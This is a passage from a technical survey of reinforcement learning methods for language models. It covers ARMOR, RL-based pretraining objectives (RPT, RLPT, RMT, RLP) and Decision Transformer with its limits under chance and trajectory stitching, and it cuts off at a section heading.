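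ARMOR makes two changes. First, it adds a correct answer, called an anchor, to each group. The reference model generates the anchor afresh for the same question. The anchor gets an advantage like any other answer in the group, so training keeps reinforcing solutions that the policy might otherwise abandon. Training skips a question if the reference model fails it or if the policy's own answers are all right or all wrong. Anchors therefore preserve what the model can do, but unlike HPT's worked solutions, they can't teach it to solve a problem on which all its attempts fail.

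The second change is to the probability ratio that PPO and its variants clip. ARMOR replaces it with

$$\frac{\alpha\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\pi_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch and $\alpha$ is now the policy's share of the mixture. Suppose $\alpha=0.8$, the clip is 0.2, and a token's probability has fallen to 1% under the policy but is 20% under the reference model. The ordinary clip would stop rewarding an increase at 1.2%, whereas the new ratio allows 2.2%. The policy can therefore recover more quickly a step that it had almost stopped using.

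ARMOR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC from 40.6 to 45.8, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 45.6 to 54.3. The starting figures are for the best DAPO checkpoints, and ARMOR then trained for at least 200 more steps. DAPO alone got worse with further training, so the extra steps don't explain the gain. But Huang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to select the checkpoints, so the scores on that test are somewhat optimistic.

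Anchors alone prevented the decline but left accuracy well below that of the full method. The new ratio alone raised peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 37 to over 40, but accuracy then collapsed. Updating the reference model every 80 to 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed, which suggests that old answers eventually limit what the model can learn.

The evidence covers two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both trained only on mathematics. Scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also rose when Huang and colleagues combined ARMOR with DAPO. When they combined it with another algorithm, QAE, mathematics scores rose by only 1.7 points and both general scores fell slightly. QAE gives about 80% of samples an advantage of zero, so many of the anchors may have had no effect.

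## Reinforcement learning as a pretraining objective

HPT, GAC and ARMOR train on questions with checkable answers, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. But a developer can turn any text into such questions by hiding what comes next and comparing the model's guess with it. In 2025 several research groups built reinforcement learning methods on this idea. The methods differ mainly in what they reward. Some rewards favour giving each continuation its true probability, and others favour always picking the most common one.

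### The next-token loss is already a policy gradient

Suppose the true next token is $x$, and imagine that the model samples a guess $a$ from its own probabilities $\pi$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla\log\pi(x)&=\frac{\nabla\pi(x)}{\pi(x)}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x]}{\pi(a)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\\&=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big],\qquad r(a)=\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x]}{\pi(a)}.\end{aligned}$$

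Next-token training is therefore a policy gradient in which the reward is $1/\pi(x)$ for a correct guess and zero for a wrong one. The reward for a correct guess is 100 if the token had probability 1%, and 2 if it had probability 50%. The model would guess the 1% token only once in a hundred tries on average, and the larger reward exactly compensates for this. Sampling is unnecessary in practice because only one term in the sum is nonzero.

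Most passages could continue in more than one way. If token $a$ comes next in a fraction $D(a)$ of cases, its average reward is $D(a)/\pi(a)$. Training settles where these averages are equal, at the familiar optimum $\pi=D$. If the reward were instead 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward for token $a$ would be $D(a)$, whatever the policy. The most common token would then always have the highest average reward, so training would keep raising its probability.

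Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the reward to see whether pretraining could give later reinforcement learning a better starting point. For the correct token they used

$$r=\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary loss. A token with probability 0.5 then gets a reward of 2, compared with 2.28 at $\beta=-0.25$ and 1.63 at $\beta=0.5$. In separate runs, wrong tokens also got a reward, either 0.1 if they were among the model's 100 most likely tokens or −0.1 if they were not.

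Changing the reward changes the equilibrium. Suppose one token comes next half the time and ten others 5% of the time each. Under the equal-reward condition, the common token gets a probability of about 52% with $\beta=-0.25$ and 47% with $\beta=0.5$. This mild distortion fits the finding that perplexity hardly changed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a model with a perplexity of 3 is about as uncertain as one choosing among three equally likely tokens.

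Wu and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on 500 billion tokens each. They trained three of the models on another 100 billion tokens and then applied GRPO to mathematics problems. Models pretrained to have lower entropy did better after reinforcement learning, although higher entropy might be expected to help exploration. In the 4-billion and 10-billion-parameter models, $\beta=-0.25$ consistently beat $\beta=0.5$, even on pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. With $\beta=0.5$, entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning and the answers became much shorter. Penalising tokens outside the top 100 also helped, most clearly in the 10-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that much of the extra entropy went to poor continuations, which don't help exploration. The 1-billion-parameter models, which went through pretraining only, had almost the same benchmark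 average at all three values of $\beta$ (31.4, 31.6 and 31.1).

### Reinforcement Pre-Training: reason, then guess

In the ordinary loss the model predicts each token at once. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), has it reason first. At each chosen position in a text, training goes as follows:

1. The model receives the text up to that position and writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess.
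2. A guess earns 1 if it exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and stops where a token stops. Any other guess earns 0.
3. GRPO, without a KL penalty, updates the model on these rewards.

Dong and colleagues trained on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many of its tokens are easy to predict, so they used a small model to measure the entropy at each position and dropped those with low entropy. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The main run had 1,000 steps of 256 positions each.

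The table gives the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly on held-out problems, at three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Reasoning made the starting model's predictions much worse, so the model first had to learn the task itself. Rewording the instructions didn't help much, since seven prompts gave initial accuracies between 3% and 6%. RPT scored three to four points higher than direct prediction, and on average it matched direct prediction by a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was still rising at 1,200 steps.

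The model also got better at answering questions, improving from 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro and from 51.2 to 56.3 on a set of 200 mathematics questions. After further reinforcement learning on similar questions, it reached 58.3, while the starting model reached 52.7 with the same training.

Dong and colleagues also trained the starting model on the same text with the next-token loss, and its score on the 200 questions fell from 51.2 to 10.7. This is a poor test of next-token training in general, because a model that had not yet learned to reason would have had less reasoning ability to lose. The starting model had learned to write long trial-and-error reasoning, which competition solutions don't contain, so imitating them probably taught it to stop reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found similar forgetting under SFT.

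Several other rewards worked about as well. One of them gave a wrong guess a reward equal to the probability the model had assigned to it, so a model could get nearly full reward by being confidently wrong. This variant did no harm, which suggests that training ended far from its optimum.

### RLPT: predicting the next sentence

An exact match on one token can be an arbitrary test, since "hence" may be as good as "therefore". Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, the source of the method called RLPT, had models predict whole sentences instead. In one task, the model reasons about a passage and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it fills in a missing sentence using the text before it and the sentence after it. A second language model acts as judge and gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the true text, and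 0 otherwise. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{next sentence}}[r]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{missing sentence}}[r],\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

In an earlier version, the prediction had to match exactly one sentence. Some sentences contained a single formula and others contained most of a solution, so the judge often rejected a prediction because it continued into the next sentence. Accepting any correct beginning of the text that followed led to longer responses and better results in mathematics.

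The text came from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, and from selected mathematics questions and answers. Base models can't reliably follow the instructions for these tasks, so Li and colleagues began with a round of SFT, which they call a cold start. They then used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-4B-Base.

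| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 59.7 | 31.3 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Cold start, RLPT | 64.8 | 39.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Cold start, RLVR | – | – | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Cold start, RLPT, RLVR | – | – | 29.9 | 29.0 |

On the two AIME tests, RLPT did almost as well as reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Doing both added another 2.3 and 1.3 points, but took more training. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same text with the next-token loss, so some of the gain may come from the text rather than from reinforcement learning.

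The cold start had a very large effect on some scores. Llama-3.2-3B-Base scored 4.2 on MMLU before the cold start, 59.4 after it, and still 59.4 after RLPT. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 4.2 means that the base model mostly failed to give answers in the expected form, so it is a poor measure of what the model knew.

### Reinforcement Mid-Training: adding the next-token loss back

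Neither RPT nor RLPT includes a next-token loss. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, restored it in a method called RMT, which uses reinforcement learning at a few selected positions and the ordinary loss everywhere else. Training maximises

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\text{selected positions})+\lambda\sum_{t\,\text{not selected}}\log\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad\lambda=0.1.$$

The paper prints the two terms with conflicting signs, presumably by mistake.

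RMT selects mostly easier positions for the first 30% of training, then shifts gradually towards harder ones until the 70% point. It also shortens the reasoning as training proceeds. After a fraction $s$ of the training steps, the prompt sets a target of $800\times0.2^{s}$ tokens of reasoning, which is 800 at the start, 358 halfway through and 160 at the end. The reward depends partly on how close the model comes to that length and partly on whether its guess is right.

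Tian and colleagues trained on about 4,000 OmniMATH examples for ten passes and tested on 200 more. The table gives next-token accuracy averaged over the three difficulty levels.

| Method | From R1-Distill-14B | From Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, no further training | 31.13 | 35.84 |
| RPT | 35.85 | – |
| RMT without the next-token loss | 33.84 | 42.40 |
| RMT | 46.87 | 59.12 |

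Removing the next-token loss lowered scores by 13 points for one model and almost 17 for the other, more than removing either the length budget or the gradual increase in difficulty. The study did not include a run with the next-token loss alone. The test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, so ordinary next-token training would probably have raised these scores too, perhaps by a lot.

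In a partial check on RPT, Tian and colleagues found about the same gain in next-token accuracy as Dong and colleagues, but no lasting benefit for problem solving. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics, the RPT model scored 48.5, below the 51.0 of its starting model, while RMT reached 54.7 from the same start. Tian and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens at this stage, whereas Dong and colleagues allowed 32,000 in their evaluation. The limit may have hurt RPT more, because its reasoning averaged 872 tokens in the next-token task, against 188 for RMT.

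### Correct guesses and calibrated probabilities

RPT, RLPT and the reinforcement part of RMT all reward a correct guess. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The table compares this reward with the average log-probability of the true token, which next-token training maximises.

| Probability the model gives A | Average correctness reward | Average log-probability |
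|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | −1.85 |
| 1 | 0.60 | minus infinity |

Suppose the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that guesses A and B at those rates is right in $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ of cases, while one that always guesses A is right in 0.6. Rewarding correctness therefore pushes the model towards certainty even where the text is uncertain. Expected log-probability, in contrast, is highest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

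At the optimum of the correctness reward, the model is badly calibrated: its probabilities no longer match how often things happen. Text sampled from it also shows distribution collapse. Dong and colleagues measure next-token accuracy, which can rise while calibration gets worse. RLPT's judge accepts any sentence with the right meaning, but if a passage could lead to two different conclusions, RLPT still rewards always predicting the likelier one.

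RMT's next-token loss helps only partly, because it leaves out the positions selected for reinforcement learning. Those are mainly uncertain positions, where the two optima differ most.

The runs so far are short and show little sign of collapse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 40.3% to 45.3% with RLPT. The correctness reward also applies only to guesses the model makes after reasoning, so it affects direct prediction only through shared parameters. The risk of collapse would grow with longer training. Collapse matters more in pretraining than in a final stage because later reinforcement learning needs a model whose answers vary.

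### RLP: rewarding a useful thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this optimum by scoring probabilities instead of guesses. The model reads a context $h$ and writes a thought $c$. The reward is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x\mid h,c)-\log \bar p(x\mid h),$$

where $x$ is the true next token, $p_\theta$ is the model and $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of its past versions, which predicts without a thought. If $\bar p$ gives the true token 0.2 and a thought raises that to 0.5, the thought earns $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. A thought that lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.69. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss that the thought brings about.

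The model writes 16 thoughts at each position. Training then works as in GRPO, except that instead of dividing each advantage by the standard deviation, the code multiplies it by 16/15 to correct for including the thought's own reward in the group's average. RLP has no KL penalty and no separate next-token loss.

This reward discourages thoughts that commit to one continuation too early. In the example with A and B, a thought that leaves the model at 60% and 40% gives an average log-probability of −0.67. If the thought instead names A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model then gives the named token 90%, A still gets 58% averaged over thoughts, but the average log-probability falls to −1.16. Consistent with this, one thought from a trained model listed possible continuations without choosing among them. The text was a news report about a school ornament competition that broke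 off at "The four winning classes will", and the thought listed what the classes receive, how the ornaments will be displayed and other guidelines as possible topics for the next sentence.

RLP preserves variety in predictions but not in thoughts, because the average reward is highest when the model always writes the most helpful thought. It also omits the part of the log-probability's gradient that trains the model to predict $x$ better given the thought, which is the ordinary next-token gradient. RLP computes its gradient only on the thought's tokens, so its predictions improve through better thoughts and any side effects of these updates on the shared parameters.

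All 16 thoughts share the same value of $\log\bar p(x\mid h)$, where $\bar p$ is the averaged model, so subtracting the group's average cancels it. By the printed equations, then, the decay rate used for $\bar p$ should make no difference. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the slow averaging makes the reward harder to exploit, and they found that a decay rate of 0.999 worked best, though the four rates they tried gave average scores within 0.7 points of one another. Either these differences are noise or the code contains something that the equations omit.

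All the RLP ablations used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose benchmark average was 34.0 before training. With thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, RLP raised the average to 42.2, and doubling the limit didn't raise it further. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5, far below where it started, possibly because the model learned to cut its reasoning short on test questions too. Using four thoughts per position instead of 16 lowered the average by less than a point, as did adding a KL penalty.

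### Is the gain more than extra compute?

Generating thoughts takes far more compute than reading text, so a fair comparison requires giving next-token training the same compute budget. Hatamizadeh and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a dataset of mixed reasoning questions.

| Training | Text used | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.19 |
| Next-token loss, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
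| Next-token loss, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

RLP scores 5.3 points higher than next-token training at matched compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues think the comparison favors next-token training, because it counts a generated token as using as much compute as a trained one, when generation uses only about a third as much. But RLP also trains on the tokens it generates, so the two compute budgets are probably closer to equal.

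A bigger concern is the learning rate, which never exceeded $10^{-6}$ in the next-token runs. The run on 170 million tokens made only about 28 updates, at six million tokens per update. Wu and colleagues used rates between $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$ when they continued pretraining their own models. The best rate depends on the model and the data, but a comparison model trained at a rate 30 times lower than usual may understate what next-token training can do.

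Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to reason before answering, as the cold start in RLPT suggests. Six training texts, from competition mathematics to ordinary web pages, gave RLP averages between about 41 and 43, so the content of the text mattered little. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP to an early checkpoint of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano, using one billion tokens. Its MMLU score went from 11.6 to 13.1, well below random guessing, while its GSM8K score rose from 29.6 to 81.4. A billion tokens of general text are unlikely to have taught the model that much arithmetic.

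SFT and RLVR also teach a model to reason before answering, so the scores after those stages are a better guide to what RLP adds.

| Model | Comparison | Lead before SFT and RLVR | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | next-token training on the same amount of text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-Nano 12B | a later checkpoint with 200 billion more tokens of pretraining | 18.5 | 2.8 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound with later training, but the lead shrinks in both cases. In the larger model, it disappears on science questions with sampled answers, where the RLP model scored 64.8 and the comparison model 66.9. A lead of two or three points after full training would still be useful to a developer if it held up against a better-tuned comparison model.

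Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When both methods rewarded the same number of positions, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7. On OmniMATH, where RPT rewarded many more positions than RLP, RLP scored 43.4 and RPT 41.7. RPT therefore doesn't need a starting model distilled from a reasoning model, although it seems to learn more slowly without one. "Base model" is a loose term here, since Nemotron-Nano's pretraining data included synthetic text from DeepSeek-R1. It is still unclear whether any of these methods would work on a model that has never seen worked reasoning.

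RLP also improved prediction of ordinary text, lowering perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 5.83 to 4.48. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the thoughts. If the model wrote a thought before each prediction in that test, the result doesn't measure how well it predicts without one, as it would in most uses of a pretrained model.

The compute needed per token limits how widely a developer could use any of these methods. In a timing test, one RLP step took 12.5 seconds and one SFT step took 5.5 seconds, but the SFT step trained on every token of its documents and the RLP step on only one token in each. The 170-million-token run had 200 steps of 512 documents, so it rewarded predictions at only about 102,000 positions. Each position needs 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 generated tokens at most. RPT needs about 7,000 generated tokens per position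 at the average length that Tian and colleagues measured. Applying RLP to every token of a billion-token corpus could take 33 trillion generated tokens, more than the 20 trillion tokens Nemotron-Nano was trained on in total.

For now, these methods make more sense as a short stage near the end of pretraining than as a replacement for next-token prediction. The largest model in the RLP experiments, Qwen3-14B-Base, improved from 60.7 to 65.0 after one billion tokens, but that test did not include a next-token prediction run for comparison.

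## Decision Transformer: conditioning actions on a desired return

All the methods described so far use the reward to determine how strongly an update changes the model's probabilities. The second route instead makes the reward part of the model's input. Researchers first developed this idea for game-playing agents and simulated robots, which take many actions in a row and may receive rewards along the way.

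### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving an agent commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The agent receives the desired reward as an input and learns to predict the action, whereas most reinforcement learning agents learn to predict the reward that an action will bring.

The training examples come from the agent's past behavior. If the agent collected 3 points over five steps, the first action in those steps is an example of how to start collecting 3 points in five steps, even if the command at the time was to collect 20. Every pair of start and end times gives another example, so a run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million.

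Two processes run in parallel. One acts in the environment under an ambitious command, such as twice the highest total reward so far, and sometimes acts at random to explore. The other trains the network on the growing record of these interactions and passes the updated parameters to the first. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the loss as $\|a-\pi(s,r)\|^2$, the squared difference between the action $a$ that the agent took and the action the network predicts from the situation $s$ and the reward $r$. The loss doesn't reward the network for high returns, so any improvement depends on the network generalising from commands it has seen carried out to more ambitious ones.

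### How Decision Transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't try anything new. They used the GPT architecture and wrote each trajectory as a sequence,

$$\hat R_1,s_1,a_1,\;\hat R_2,s_2,a_2,\;\dots,\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}r_{t'}.$$

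Here $s_t$ is the state (such as a screen image or a robot's joint positions), $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go. If a trajectory's three rewards are 0, 2 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3.

The model receives the most recent $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens, and learns to predict each action from what comes before it. When the actions are discrete, as in a video game, the loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the action tokens:

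$$L=-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid\hat R_{\le t},\,s_{\le t},\,a_{<t}).$$

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Chen and colleagues used the squared error instead. Training the model to also predict states and returns didn't improve its performance.

To use the model, someone chooses a target return, such as an expert's score, and supplies it as the first token. The model then picks an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The code subtracts the reward from the target and supplies the remainder as the next return token. With a target of 5 and a first reward of 2, the next return token is 3. Chen and colleagues contrast this with controlled text generation, where the label usually stays the same throughout.

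### Results against value learning and imitation

Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with two other ways of learning from recorded data. Behaviour cloning trains the same network on the same actions but leaves out the return token. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates each action's value, the return the agent can expect after taking it. It updates each value using the estimated value of the next state, a method called dynamic programming, and keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the data.

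The Atari agents learned from 1% of the experience of an earlier game-playing agent, and their scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100. The robot scores are averages over three simulated walking or running robots from the D4RL benchmark, with an expert policy at 100. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. "Medium-replay" data are everything an agent recorded while learning to reach that level, and "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert. In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third. It receives a reward only at the door, and it trains on random walks.

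| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Robots, medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Robots, medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| Robots, medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 walks | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 walks | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

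On the medium robot data, Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning have the same average score. One policy produced all of that data, so the trajectories have similar returns and the return token adds little information. The token helps much more when the data mixes good and bad trajectories.

A developer could also discard the bad trajectories and clone the rest. Cloning the best 10% did about as well as Decision Transformer on the robots, as did cloning only the successful walks in Key-to-Door. On Atari, however, cloning the best 10% scored only 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, probably because a tenth of the small Atari dataset was too little to learn the games from. Decision Transformer could also learn from the low-scoring play, just as the company's model in the opening example learns English from rude replies.

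CQL does poorly in Key-to-Door because of the long gap between the key and the reward. It has to pass the reward back through its estimates one step at a time, whereas a return token puts that information beside every action. Chen and colleagues tested this on a hopping robot by withholding all rewards until the last step. With the medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's only slipped from 107.6 to 107.3.

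Later comparisons were less favourable. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) compared Decision Transformer and a simpler return-conditioned network with two newer value-based methods. The value-based methods did better on most of the D4RL datasets, most clearly when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Return conditioning did well on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, where the examples were good but covered few situations.

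### When a high return is luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The data contain 500 trials of each, so about 50 trials paid 10, and all of those were gambles. A model trained on these data and given a target of 10 will always gamble, and it will earn 1 on average. More data won't change this, because the model has correctly learned which action comes before a return of 10.

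With unlimited data, the policy that return conditioning learns is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)},$$

where $g$ is the target return and $\beta$ is now the policy that produced the data. This is Bayes' rule again, with $\beta$ as the prior. The policy therefore favours actions that are likely to produce exactly the target return. Their average return, which a policy gradient would maximise, doesn't enter the formula.

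In this example the user can avoid the problem by asking for 5, which the gamble never pays. But the user would have to know that 5 is the best reliable return, and sometimes even knowing the best reliable return isn't enough. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always pays 1 and gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the data contain equal numbers of each action, a third of the trials that paid 1 came from that gamble. A model with a target of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

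In another case, from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target return makes the model reliably choose the better move. Suppose a good move appears in 10% of the games in the data and wins 90% of the time, while a bad move appears in the other 90% of games and wins 10% of the time. Each move then accounts for 9 wins in every 100 games. A model given the target "win" therefore chooses each move half the time and wins half its games, though it could win 90% by always choosing the good move.

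### Conditions for near-optimal behaviour

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning works well under three conditions:

- The environment is nearly deterministic. At every step, the reward and next state follow a fixed rule except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The data cover the target. From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the trajectories achieve exactly the target return.
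- The target falls by the amount of each reward, as it does in Decision Transformer.

If a task lasts $H$ steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2.$$

In a ten-step task where something unexpected happens once in 10,000 steps, the shortfall is at most about 1 point out of a possible 10 if 1% of trajectories achieve the target. If only one trajectory in 10,000 does, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 are available. Randomness matters more when the target is rare because lucky trajectories can make up a large share of those that reach it. In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the shortfall is too. The policy is then optimal if the target is the best possible return and occurs in the data.

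These results assume unlimited data and a network that can fit it. With finite data, a low $\alpha$ is a problem even in a deterministic environment, because the model has few examples to learn from.

### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal gives it no information about how the environment's randomness will turn out. In the gambling example, the average return of gambling meets this condition, but a return of 10 does not, because the gamble always won in the trials that paid 10.

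Their method, ESPER, therefore replaces each return with an average:

1. One network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. A second network tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. The first network learns to make the actions easier to predict and the next states harder, so it has a reason to remove any trace of luck from the clusters.
2. A third network estimates the average return of each cluster.
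3. A Decision Transformer trains on the same trajectories, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, an ideal clustering puts all gambles in one cluster, with an average return of 1, and all safe actions in another, with an average return of 5. The highest label is then 5, and conditioning on it produces the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with random outcomes: their gambling problem, a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, and Connect Four. The Connect Four opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, so part of the data showed an agent winning by luck with a poor strategy. The best possible average return on each task is 1.

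| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the gain in Connect Four is uncertain, because the paper's text gives Decision Transformer's best return there as 0.2. In the game 2048, training Decision Transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them didn't help.

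*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) argues that ESPER handles random changes of state but not random rewards. If a gamble's result appears only in the reward, the network that predicts next states can't detect that a cluster contains only wins. The paper also points out that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and the policy will then mix them.

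Their own method replaces the return with a learned summary $z$ of how the trajectory continues. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions, but training penalises it for containing anything about rewards or states that the history and current action don't already reveal. In terms of mutual information, which is zero when one variable says nothing about another, the constraints are

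$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid\text{history},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid\text{history},s_t,a_t)=0.$$

A summary $z$ doesn't specify how good the outcome is, so the method also trains a value function to estimate the average return for each summary. To act, the agent samples many summaries and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues report that the method performs significantly better than Decision Transformer in environments with highly random rewards and transitions.

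They also explain that a KL penalty on $z$ is not enough because it limits all information about the future, whether it concerns the agent's choices or randomness in the environment. A penalty strong enough to remove the information about randomness also removes the variety of behaviours that the summary should distinguish.

Both repairs estimate an average return, as value-based methods do and the original Decision Transformer does not. They still train the policy with supervised learning, but the complete systems are no longer simple. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its two opposing networks can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

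### Joining parts of different trajectories

Return conditioning has a second weakness that doesn't depend on luck. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) notes that Decision Transformer has a limited ability to "stitch", or combine parts of suboptimal trajectories into an optimal one.

Suppose half of the recorded journeys from A reach a junction, B, but all of these then take the wrong turning. Other journeys start at C, pass through B and reach the goal, for a return of 1. The best route from A goes to B and then takes the correct turning. A value-based method can find this route because it learns from the journeys from C that B is worth 1, and therefore that going from A to B is worth 1. But no recorded journey from A has a return of 1, so a return-conditioned model has no example of how to achieve that return from A.

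Decision Transformer's memory can make this worse. Even if the agent reaches B with the return token still at 1, its history includes A, and every recorded journey from A took the wrong turning at B. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a navigation task of this kind. A simpler network that used only the current position did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The simpler network also failed when they added misleading trajectories from the starting area. It had succeeded before by following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the return token was useful.

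Conditioning on return can also fail in a deterministic environment if the data contain too few good trajectories. Suppose the first action is a choice between A and B. After A, each correct step is worth 1, and the policy that generated the data gets 10% of steps right. After B, each correct step is worth 0.5, and the policy gets half of them right. A total of 3 requires three correct steps after A or six after B, and the six after B are about 16 times as likely. Asking for a total of 3 therefore favours B, the worse choice. Only a total that B can never reach would identify A as better, and in a 20-step task fewer than one trajectory in ten billion has such a total. A value-based method needs examples only of the individual steps.

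Chen and colleagues give an example that looks like stitching, in which a model trained on random walks through a small graph produced the shortest paths. However, at each node they had the model generate the highest return it predicted was possible from there, instead of subtracting rewards from the first target. Resetting the target could help in the journey example, provided the model's predictions didn't depend on where the agent had come from. Researchers have since developed several variants that deal with stitching, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching "the central limitation".

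### Requested and achieved returns

A return token is most useful as a control if the agent achieves roughly the return the user requests. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that it correlated highly with the achieved return on every task. The two matched almost exactly in Pong and on two of the robots. These environments are deterministic or nearly so. On Paster and colleagues' tasks, which involve chance, Decision Transformer didn't match its targets well, whereas ESPER could be set to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games of 2048.

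When the target lies outside the data, the formula for the policy divides zero by zero, and the agent's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates. Chen and colleagues found that in Seaquest, a target above the best score in the data sometimes led the agent to beat that score. In other tasks, according to *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), setting the target too high can give poor and "sometimes catastrophic" results. Choosing a sensible target can therefore require expert knowledge of the task. A user who can test the agent safely can try several targets, but offline methods are most useful when such tests are expensive or dangerous.

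### Online training and the added gradient

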